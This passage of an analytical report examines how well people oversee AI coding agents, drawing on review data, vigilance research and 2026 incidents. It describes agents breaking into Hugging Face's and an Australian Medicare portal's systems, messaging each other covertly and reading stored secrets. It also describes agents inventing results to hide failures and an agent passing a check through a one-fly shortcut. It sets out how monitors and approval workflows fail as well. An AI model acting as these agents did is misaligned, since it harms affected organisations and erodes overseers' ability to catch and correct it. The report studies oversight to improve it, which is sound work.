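Earlier data comes from Faros, a company that sells software for measuring and managing AI coding. In July 2025 it published data logged by the work tools of 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that merged pull requests rose 98% and completed tasks rose 21%, so reviewers had about twice as many changes to check for a fifth more finished work. Company-wide measures in the July data stayed flat. Bowley (2025), in *New research shows AI-assisted coding isn’t moving delivery*,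 adds from the same research that review times rose 91%, pull requests were 154% bigger, and bugs per developer rose 9%. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a literature review, names code review as a bottleneck, but its 98% and 91% figures come from the same Faros data.

The Faros data come from many companies, unlike He and colleagues' data. However, they show only a correlation with AI adoption, and the teams that adopted AI most eagerly may differ in other ways. Faros also has a commercial interest in concluding that companies need better measurement.

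The same caution applies to Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which covers 22,000 developers and is much gloomier. Faros reports that with high AI adoption, the median review time was five times as long, bugs per pull request rose by 28.7%, and incidents per pull request more than tripled. Incidents are failures in software that customers are already using, and He and colleagues had no data on them. If Faros' incident figure is sound, it supports the view that reverts are too coarse a measure. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* adds that 31.3% more pull requests merged without any review. If that is an increase in the count rather than the share, it is less alarming, because the total number of pull requests grew too. An AI agent reviewed only a quarter of the pull requests in the 2026 data, so the company with 84% was unusually far ahead.

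### What reviewers report

Records of approvals don't show what the reviewers were doing at the time. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers directly, interviewing 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom had heavy review loads, and then surveying 2,590 others in July and August 2026.

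Of the developers who could compare with the time before AI-written code, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews, and 22% found it easier. 47% said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. Far more felt increased pressure to review quickly than felt reduced pressure. One interviewee said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". These are people's impressions, and only about 9% of those invited took part. Overworked reviewers may have been keener to answer, or may have had no time to. But the answers fit the growth in silent approvals that He and colleagues counted elsewhere.

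The focus of review has also changed. In the survey, 71% agreed that they now concentrate more on questions such as design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. This may be a sensible division of labour, with AI reviewers handling the small faults, but several answers suggest that it is partly forced. Authors are more often unable to explain their own changes, and reviewers spend more effort working out whether a change addresses the right problem. Interviewees used to adjust their care to the author, reading a trusted colleague's work quickly. They lost this main shortcut just as the volume of work rose, because they can no longer tell how much of a change the colleague wrote or even looked at. One said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny he would give an intern's.

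Using AI to help with reviewing did not clearly make it easier to keep up. About 82% of the respondents had tried it, and most of those thought it made their reviews better and faster. Yet they had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who hadn't used it, perhaps because people who are behind are more likely to try it. Someone still has to check the AI's comments, and even a good AI reviewer saves little time if a person then repeats its work. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

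When the researchers asked which measures other than AI review had helped most, the most common answer was making authors check their own pull requests before submitting them, followed by telling reviewers what the author intended. Both measures move work from the reviewer to the author, which makes sense where the author has time to spare. But if the author is an agent and its supervisor is also the reviewer, as with the engineer and her twenty agents, the work comes back to the supervisor.

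### The opposite trend in open source

In open-source software, where anyone can propose a change, human review of agents' work seems to have increased. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests by agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the usual rate for pull requests by people.

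This trend covers only agents' pull requests, which started from a very low level of review, whereas the company's figures cover all its code. The incentives also differ, because the volunteers who maintain an open-source project can leave a stranger's pull request unmerged, and no executive has told them to merge twice as many. People may review more when they are free to accept less, although the study doesn't test this.

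Agarwal and colleagues also show that such findings can easily reverse depending on who counts as an independent reviewer. In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who looked at the change was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author seems better for assessing supervision, because the developer may well bring any misunderstanding behind the instruction to the review, while a second person might not.

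Agarwal and colleagues then used an AI model to sort 3,100 web articles and discussion threads in which practitioners write about review. Some writers think human review is now the main delay, others that it is no longer needed, and others that teams which stop reviewing will stop understanding their own software. The researchers used these accounts to build a theory, which they offer as a set of hypotheses to test, that the effect of agents on software depends on how a team organises its reviews and how expert its people are. This would at least explain why a company and a group of open-source projects could move in opposite directions with similar tools.

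### Producing less

Evidence from companies shows that work queued for a while, then human review became thinner and automated review increased greatly. Companies added some reviewers, but not enough. There is little evidence that any company chose to produce less. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the target was the number of merged pull requests, so slowing agents down to match the reviewers' capacity would have counted as failure. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 31% of respondents had seen more people or hours assigned to review. Only 18% had seen a rule that blocked pull requests above a certain size or complexity, which limits the size of each change but not necessarily the total.

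Reid and colleagues recommend a firmer limit. An organisation would set the maximum load that a reviewer can sustain, with separate limits for work of different risk, and would track how long items wait and how long reviewers spend on them. It would also plant known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, which is one of the few ways to tell whether someone who approves work without comment has checked it carefully. When the load passed the limit, the system would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. Low-risk changes that are easy to undo could skip human review under a rule made in advance. Similarly, He and colleagues advise companies to decide beforehand which changes may skip review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

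The engineer could review one night's work by sixteen agents if she did nothing else all day. Under such a limit, at least four of her twenty agents would stay switched off overnight unless a colleague shared the reading. Her company would be paying for a tool it only partly used, and her colleagues would be waiting for jobs that an agent could have finished by morning.

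## Why people check less well as they supervise more

The limit of sixteen agents depends on the engineer checking as carefully at five in the afternoon as at nine in the morning, and as well after two years of supervising as in her first week. Research on people who monitor machines gives little reason to expect either. Attention can fade within an hour, and unused skills fade over months and years.

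### Attention during a long watch

Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing rare events over a long period. The psychologist Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s by asking people to watch a pointer step round a clock face and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the session went on. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms, concludes from such studies that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. A classic way to keep operators attentive is to make them write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

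An AI agent is much busier than a quiet control panel, but harmful actions are still rare. Anthropic tested how well people notice them, using its coding agent Claude Code, which can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. The company hired 1,053 testers to use it in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

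Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in people doing badly. The testers also had no project of their own at risk and may have clicked faster than they would at work. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% in the share who caught it compares different people and may not show a decline in vigilance. Those who reached fifty requests may have been fast clickers from the start. It is harder to dismiss the finding that more than four in five testers missed the command even when they were fresh.

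### Several tasks at once

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Complacency appears when people's own tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. While the engineer reads one agent's payment code, she has little attention left for the nineteen agents that seem to be doing fine. Paying less attention to a system that is usually right is sensible up to a point, but its rare failures then tend to happen in work that nobody is checking.

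Automation bias means giving a system's output too much weight. A person may miss a fault because the system raised no alarm, or may follow the system's advice when other information contradicts it. The World Economic Forum commentary *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made such errors about 55% of the time, even though they could have checked the information they needed.

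Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. Telling reviewers to be careful therefore probably won't be enough, and a second reviewer who reads the same confident summary may make the same mistake as the first.

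### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge's main argument is that a designer who automates everything he can leaves the operator with the tasks he couldn't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

The supervisor also loses the practice that would prepare her to take over. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new target level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. When she has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already, so she needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

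Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned their skills under manual control, and that the next generation would never learn those skills. The engineer knows the shop's payment code because she wrote much of it. A successor who has only supervised agents would have to judge changes to code that neither the successor nor the engineer wrote.

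The operator also needs situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing now and understanding what that implies. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. If the engineer needed 15 minutes to do the same for each of her twenty jobs, it would take her five hours before she judged any of them.

Automation can also make trouble harder to see. An automatic controller may compensate for a developing fault until it no longer can, so the operator sees nothing unusual until late. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems "should fail obviously". An AI agent that quietly writes code to work around a broken service hides the failure instead.

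Some of this does not carry over to code review. A code reviewer doesn't need a plant operator's fine timing, and reading code all day gives her some practice. She can also usually leave a doubtful change unmerged while she thinks, whereas an operator may have only minutes. But it is still hard to check a machine that works faster than its supervisor. Bainbridge points out that if an operator has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even when others would be more efficient. Few companies are likely to slow their agents down for this purpose.

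### Shortcuts that developers take

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. Most rarely watched an agent work. They set limits beforehand, agreed on a plan with the agent and reviewed the result using four shortcuts they had developed.

Several people treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent then did. This saves a lot of reading, and checking a plan early can catch a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. But the plan can't show whether the agent departed from it. Many also took passed tests as proof that the code was correct, though some added that this works only if the tests are good, and one argued that people must take full responsibility for the tests.

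Developers skimmed the code and the agent's explanations, expecting problems to stand out. One compared the agent's changes with the reasons it had given for them, which can show that its account is consistent but not that it is right. Developers also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know. One shipped a feature in the programming language Go after learning it for less than a month. This developer had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted to not knowing Go well enough to judge.

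The developers had reasons for taking these shortcuts. One found that even changing a font size in agent-written code took a long time, because they first had to understand the code to find the right place. If a developer asked the agent to fix a fault, the agent might change other things too, so the developer had to review everything again. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair for some of them, particularly where developers checked more carefully when mistakes mattered more. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, and another, who worked on a large shared system, read and approved every line.

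Twelve of the seventeen developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and the interviews relied on the developers' own accounts of what they did, without measuring how many faults they missed. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which they could check at the end. An overnight run leaves much more to read, so supervisors are probably more tempted to rely on the plan and the tests.

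### Approving and interrupting

Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were harmless. The silent approvals in the company records that He and colleagues studied don't prove it either. The planted commands are better evidence because everyone should have refused them.

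Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3% of its individual requests, according to Anthropic. People may think harder about a plan, which tells them what the agent intends to do and why. But they can also reject a safe plan because they dislike it, so the gap doesn't only reflect how carefully they read.

Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

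New Claude Code users let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions, and long-standing users do so in over 40%, as The Decoder reports from Anthropic's data. Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, in about 5% of turns at first and 9% later, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's own text reposted by The Greek Courier. Claude Code still asked for approval by default when Anthropic collected these data, so part of the shift from approving each action to watching and interrupting may be due to the time people took to find the auto-approve setting.

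For a user who stays at the desk, the change is probably an improvement. Someone who watches the work can notice that the agent has misunderstood the job, which is hard to tell from a single command. The user also loses little by giving up approval requests if she was going to approve nearly all of them. Still, she can interrupt only after an action has begun, and the agent may delete a database before she finishes reading the command. The 9% includes the times people stepped in but not the times they should have and didn't, so it can't show that experienced users catch more problems.

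This change makes oversight worse when agents run unattended overnight. An experienced user who lets every action through and then goes home is no longer reviewing the agents' actions and can't interrupt them either. Letting everything through may be reasonable during the day, when the user can step in, but it can leave nobody in control after 18:00.

### The argument of Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi

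*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) combines many of these findings to argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities people need to do it.

One argument for human judgement while agents are running is that agents can take costly or irreversible actions, and nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do. Thorough testing of long sequences of actions also costs more than most companies can afford, and reviewing only the output misses some errors. These points support having someone able to intervene, but they don't establish that a person has to judge every step.

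The next premise is that present tools overload the user. She has to do her own work while approving the agent's actions, checking its accuracy and foreseeing side effects. The plans, commands and explanations she has to work from arrive faster than she can read them. This premise has the most direct support, since both the interviews with developers and Anthropic's experiment concern people using agents.

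Mitchell and colleagues then argue that using agents weakens people's ability to oversee them. People who delegate a task have fewer occasions to look for evidence, doubt an answer or solve the problem themselves, and beginners may never learn to do so. The support for this argument comes mostly from research on older automation, the loss of professional skills and the use of chatbots. They cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. By their own account, the reduction appeared during use, so it doesn't show how a supervisor's judgement changes over several years. They describe no study that tested supervisors of agents repeatedly over months to see whether they caught fewer faults. Bainbridge gave good reasons to expect such a decline, but nobody seems to have measured it in people who supervise agents.

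The last premise is that training can reward agents for whatever tired supervisors approve. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and may also use approvals and similar signals to judge whether an agent did well. Suppose a tired supervisor approves a doubtful plan because it reads smoothly, when an alert one would have refused it. If the developer counts that approval as success, training rewards the agent for the plan. The agent may then learn to write more confident summaries and simpler plans, which people check even less. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval is easier to get than correct work.

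Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and cite studies that support parts of it. In those studies, people preferred and trusted models that were too quick to agree with them, and agents concealed failures by inventing files or results. These findings make the loop plausible but don't show that it has occurred in any deployed agent. Its strength would depend on how much weight developers give to users' approvals compared with other signals, such as whether the code works, and the paper gives no figures for this.

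#### Three objections

One objection is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a sequence of actions that the user has to track. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adapt, and that better reasoning can make some errors worse, such as inventing a tool that doesn't exist. The older research on complacency is a stronger answer, because it found the problem in experts, and simple practice didn't remove it. But people can adapt by changing what they check, as experienced Claude Code users seem to have done.

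Better explanations and logs won't fully solve the problem. Explanations can be wrong, and they can increase trust that an agent hasn't earned. A supervisor too tired to read the code may also be too tired to read the explanation, and no interface will remove a production target that rewards quick approval. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better explanations and logs to be the solution, and several of their own proposals are for better tools.

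The third objection is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that laws and safety rules require oversight now. They add that training agents on people's preferences can't fix a problem caused by people preferring the wrong things.

A weaker version of the objection still holds despite this reply. Suppose that agents make 10 serious faults in every 1,000 jobs and the supervisor catches half, so 5 get through. Better agents make only 1, but the supervisor, who now rarely sees a fault, catches only one in ten. An average of 0.9 gets through, so the work is safer even though she has become much worse at checking it. The World Economic Forum commentary, which warns that capability and oversight risk rise together, doesn't cover this case. But if the company responds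 by running 10,000 jobs instead of 1,000, an average of 9 faults get through, more than the original 5. And if the remaining faults are the rarest and most damaging ones, even a smaller number could do more harm.

### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

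- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it

These duties don't apply yet because the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026. They will now take effect on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Even then, they won't cover many agents. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education. The engineer's twenty coding agents for an online shop would probably not be high-risk.

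A team of agents that assesses applications to a vocational college would probably count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Suppose one admissions officer receives 300 of its recommendations a day. If she works eight hours without a break, she has 96 seconds for each. That is certainly enough time to override or stop the system, and it may be enough to interpret a simple recommendation. But she is unlikely to be able to interpret one that depends on a long file and a dozen steps by the agent. Under the Act, she should also be aware of automation bias, but the research suggests that awareness doesn't prevent it.

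She could still meet the requirement, because Article 14 concerns oversight of the system and doesn't require a person to read every output in full. She might study a sample closely, look for patterns across the rest and concentrate on unusual cases, which the system would have to be designed to show her. If she is expected to guarantee all 300 individually, she probably can't oversee them effectively, even if she signs each one. European data protection law sets a similar condition for decisions that significantly affect people. According to the World Economic Forum commentary, regulators want the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

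Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems that companies build to run largely without people. The problem is clearest at night, when the admissions officer can't use her power to stop the agents unless something wakes her.

### What might help the overseer

A company can plant errors in the work to measure how much a reviewer misses, as Reid and colleagues also recommend and Anthropic did in its experiment. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or get more training. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep its operator awake, because the operator would stop trusting it. A company can reduce that problem by telling reviewers that it plants errors and pointing out each one afterwards. It also needs to make sure that none remain in the finished work.

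The method needs many planted errors to measure one person reliably. If a reviewer catches five of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. If she catches fifty of a hundred, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. At one planted error per hundred items, the admissions officer would see three a day, so reaching a hundred would take nearly seven weeks. The result would also apply only to the kinds of error that somebody thought of planting.

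Research on vigilance directly supports breaks, rotation between tasks and shorter shifts, none of which depends on tired people noticing that they are tired. Their effect on people who supervise agents is unknown. In Anthropic's experiment, even a break that fully restored a tired tester would have raised the chance of refusing the dangerous command only from about 5% to about 17%, because testers often weren't checking carefully even when fresh.

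Practice without AI addresses the slower loss of skill. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift or, where that was impossible, practise on a simulator. Pilots regularly fly without the autopilot for the same reason. The engineer could do one of her twenty jobs herself each day, chosen from code she increasingly leaves to agents. The case for this comes from control rooms and cockpits, and a company that tried it would lose output immediately for a benefit that is hard to see. Nobody can rehearse a failure that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge also recommended teaching general ways of solving problems. She thought that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience of trouble.

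Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's. This makes reviewers less likely to simply agree with the agent, but initial evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. Recording a judgement also takes time, so it suits a few important decisions better than 300 routine ones. Companies could measure whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, which may mean that reviewers are paying less attention. That amounts to workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know about it can leave a page open without reading it.

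Asking people to approve fewer but more important decisions looks the most promising, because it also reduces the load that causes fatigue. An agent would work freely within set limits, present related changes together and ask separately only about actions with serious consequences. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with decisions of this size, although nobody has shown that they catch dangerous actions more often. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Such reviews work when the reviewer is rested and present. If the engineer's agent asks at 02:00 to move the shop's customer records to a new database, it has to wait seven hours for her answer or go ahead without it.

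## Mistakes made while nobody is watching

If an agent goes ahead at 02:00 without an answer and gets it wrong, the customer records stay wrong until at least 09:00. Detection delay is the time between a harmful action and the moment a person learns of it. Too much work lengthens the delay because a fault goes unnoticed until somebody reads that far. Absence also lengthens it, but for a different reason. A supervisor at her desk with too much to read can still answer a question, take a call from an angry customer or stop everything when an alarm goes off. Once she has gone home, nobody does these things, even if she left only one agent running and its work would take five minutes to read.

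Suppose that moving the records deletes every customer's phone number. The mistake goes unnoticed for the first seven hours because the engineer is away. If she reviews that job last, at 17:00, the volume of work adds another eight hours. If she then reads it too quickly to notice the deletion, nobody finds out until a courier can't reach a customer. More reviewers in the morning would shorten only the eight-hour wait for review.

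### How much can go wrong in one night

A consequential action is one that changes something outside the agent's own workspace, such as sending a message, spending money or altering a live database. The average number of harmful ones before anybody finds out is:

harmful actions before discovery = consequential actions per hour × share that are harmful × hours unnoticed

Suppose a company leaves 100 agents running, each takes 30 consequential actions an hour, one action in 10,000 is harmful, and nobody looks for 15 hours:

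100 × 30 × 1/10,000 × 15 = 4.5

Agents whose actions are harmless 99.99% of the time would still take four or five harmful actions overnight, on average. Over a weekend, from 18:00 on Friday to 09:00 on Monday, they would take about 19. At the same rates, the engineer's twenty agents would average 0.9 a night. All these rates are invented, and a company is least likely to know the share of actions that are harmful.

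Checking more often reduces the number of harmful actions when they have a common cause, such as a badly worded instruction, because the supervisor can correct the cause after discovering the first one. If the actions are unrelated slips, there will still be 4.5 of them in a night with hourly checks, though each will go uncorrected for an hour at most.

The average is also misleading when mistakes share a cause. If the agents all make the same mistake, an average of 4.5 harmful actions a night could mean 45 on one night in ten and none on the other nine. The company could then go a week without any and conclude that the agents were safe to leave alone. It would soon notice unrelated mistakes, because only about one night in ninety would pass without a harmful action.

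### What a delay costs

The cost of finding out late depends on whether somebody can reverse the action and whether later work builds on it. These examples come from the online shop:

| | Nothing builds on it | Later work builds on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A misspelt product name, which takes a minute to fix at any hour | A wrong tax rate in a shared table, which makes every report based on it wrong too |
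| Irreversible | An e-mail that tells a supplier the shop's highest acceptable price | A cancelled delivery that the supplier won't reinstate, after which other agents rewrite the stock plan |

Learning about the e-mail to the supplier sooner hardly helps. The harm is done at 02:00, and finding out at 02:01 only prevents a second e-mail. A company that wants to avoid such actions has to control them beforehand. Early detection is much more useful for the tax rate error, because it reduces the amount of work that has to be checked. If an error is equally likely at any point in a 15-hour run, an average of seven and a half hours of work follows it. If all twenty agents use the same table, that is 150 agent-hours to check and perhaps redo.

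Some actions can be undone only for a while. The shop can restore the missing phone numbers from a backup, but restoring the whole database at 09:00 would also erase every order since 02:00. Somebody therefore has to separate the good changes from the bad ones.

How far an error spreads also depends on the kind of work. Reid and colleagues point out that software errors tend to surface quickly, but long-range plans have nothing to be checked against, and early errors compound over every later step. In this respect, it is riskier to leave an agent team alone overnight to work on a market strategy than to fix a crashing checkout page.

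Harm can also build up from actions that look harmless individually. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Over a month, Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the shop lost money. An observer who watched any one sale could have taken it for an ordinary promotion. Someone had to add up the sales to find the problem, so how soon it was found depended on how often somebody did the accounts.

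### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11 to 13 July, a Saturday to Monday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that the company detected it "earlier this week", which suggests a delay of about two days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, says that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That doesn't quite fit OpenAI's dates, because the attack would then have ended after 13 July.

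At that point Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI found the connection on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, and announced it the next day.

People at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of test. The on-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July they took the affected service offline. But the incident leaders did not understand what the messages between agents meant, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. In this case people saw the activity, and the delay came from misjudging it.

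The quickest documented catch came on Sunday 19 July, when an alert at 12:03 UTC drew attention to agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. The most serious actions in OpenAI's timeline for that day came after the alert and included reading 956 stored secrets, such as access credentials. A company therefore has to count the time it takes to respond as well as to notice.

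An OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal almost three months before the company e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending when it got into the files early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review, and the company e-mailed the agency on 10 September. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later and began to check it on Monday 14 September.

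The agency began its first checks 87 days after the agent acted. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI knew, about 29 more before it told the agency, and another four before the agency began to check. Those last four days had ordinary causes. OpenAI's message went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day and which attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, so the harm was probably small. If the action had been more damaging, the same delay could have led to serious harm.

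Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own tests had involved incidents dating back to April. Three to four months passed between the earliest incident and its disclosure, although Anthropic's staff may have known about it sooner.

Most of these incidents happened in tests or training runs, not in ordinary work for customers. OpenAI (2026) states that in the Hugging Face case it had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse cyberattacks, to measure what they could do. The agent in the Medicare case also lacked the usual safeguards of public models. An engineer who runs coding agents with those safeguards on should expect fewer such actions, though how many fewer is unknown.

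Published figures are not enough to calculate how often agents take harmful actions. Information Age reports that OpenAI's retrospective review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but nobody has published how many consequential actions those runs contained or how many harmful ones the review missed. Because the known cases include only harmful actions that somebody found, they probably leave out the longest delays before discovery.

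Outside checks on OpenAI's account are also limited. The company asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face incident, but only for 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings in May and June and the response on 19 July fall outside those dates, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of them.

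### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

A supervisor who returns in the morning and checks the work may still miss a fault. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes how this happens in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Passi and Singh call overseeing an agent before a run "steering", during a run "monitoring", and after a run "auditing".

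In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average those results across the group. The agent instead used one fly's data for all of them. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. A supervisor who checked only the answer would have accepted it, and might have used the same agent on another group of flies where the shortcut gave a wrong result.

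Reading through the steps takes time, though. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a team of five agents, on the question of which US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to name two cities. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take 29 minutes, more than the engineer has for an agent's whole night of work. The agents' own explanations would be shorter, but Passi and Singh warn that these are often unreliable.

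Software can read some of the logs. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the July intrusion and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. But Hugging Face already knew that something had gone wrong, whereas the engineer has to decide which of twenty ordinary-looking logs to examine that closely.

The laboratory's lead researcher used a simple plot for monitoring. A walking fly moves its left and right front legs alternately, so two lines showing their positions should rise and fall in opposite directions. If they don't, he can see within seconds that the analysis has gone wrong. Other faults don't show up in the plot. Some programming languages number the first item in a list zero and others number it one. If an agent moves data between them without correcting for this, every label ends up one video frame away from the movement it describes,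 but the plot still looks right.

Passi and Singh conclude that designers should show supervisors a few signs they can act on instead of a scrolling log. The advice is sensible, but the laboratory wasn't a full test of it, because the team mostly examined the agents' work after each run and didn't watch them continuously. An overnight version would also need software that checks whether the lines alternate and stops the run if they don't.

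Steering suits unattended work best because the supervisor does it before she leaves. The laboratory compared short instructions, which gave the goal, the data and the desired output, with long ones that added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made pieces of code. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the long instructions but processed more text, which made it cost more to run. Long instructions also take an expert's time and require the expert to foresee the agent's mistakes, and few people would think to tell an agent not to use one fly to represent the rest.

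These examples come from one laboratory, where the researchers knew the correct method and had designed the tasks. They show how a check can miss a fault, but not how often that happens.

### Ways to shorten or limit the delay

Passi and Singh argue that organisations should choose where to keep some friction, meaning points where a person can inspect, redirect or stop the work. Each way of doing this reduces output, takes up staff time or does both.

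#### Checkpoints and night calls

At a checkpoint, the agent stops and waits for a person. The engineer could require one before any change to customer records, but a job that reached that point at 02:00 would lose seven hours. A checkpoint every three hours would limit how much work can build on an unnoticed error, but an agent that starts at 18:00 would stop at 21:00 and, with nobody there to approve the first checkpoint, lose four fifths of the night. Checkpoints therefore make most sense before irreversible actions, especially if the agent has another job to do while it waits. They also require the supervisor to understand half-finished work, which can be harder than judging finished work.

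A company can reduce the wait by making sure alerts reach staff outside working hours. After the July incident, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes when its monitors flag worrying activity, and the most severe alerts now page them at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also developing a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. Hugging Face changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

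The test on 27 June continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under OpenAI's new rule, it would have stopped unless they could show that the alert was false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company reached that conclusion afterwards, when it knew what to look for. Under the new rule, false alarms will wake staff and pause work, and how often they occur depends on the quality of the AI monitors, which a later section covers.

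#### Limits on unattended work

Supervisors can also limit what an agent can do while they are away by restricting it to certain folders and services, capping its spending, or letting it read live data but not change it. These limits don't shorten the delay, but they reduce the number of consequential actions during it. If they removed nine tenths of those actions and the rest were no riskier, the 100 agents would average 0.45 harmful actions a night instead of 4.5. A ban on selling below cost would have prevented some of the vending machine's losses even with nobody watching.

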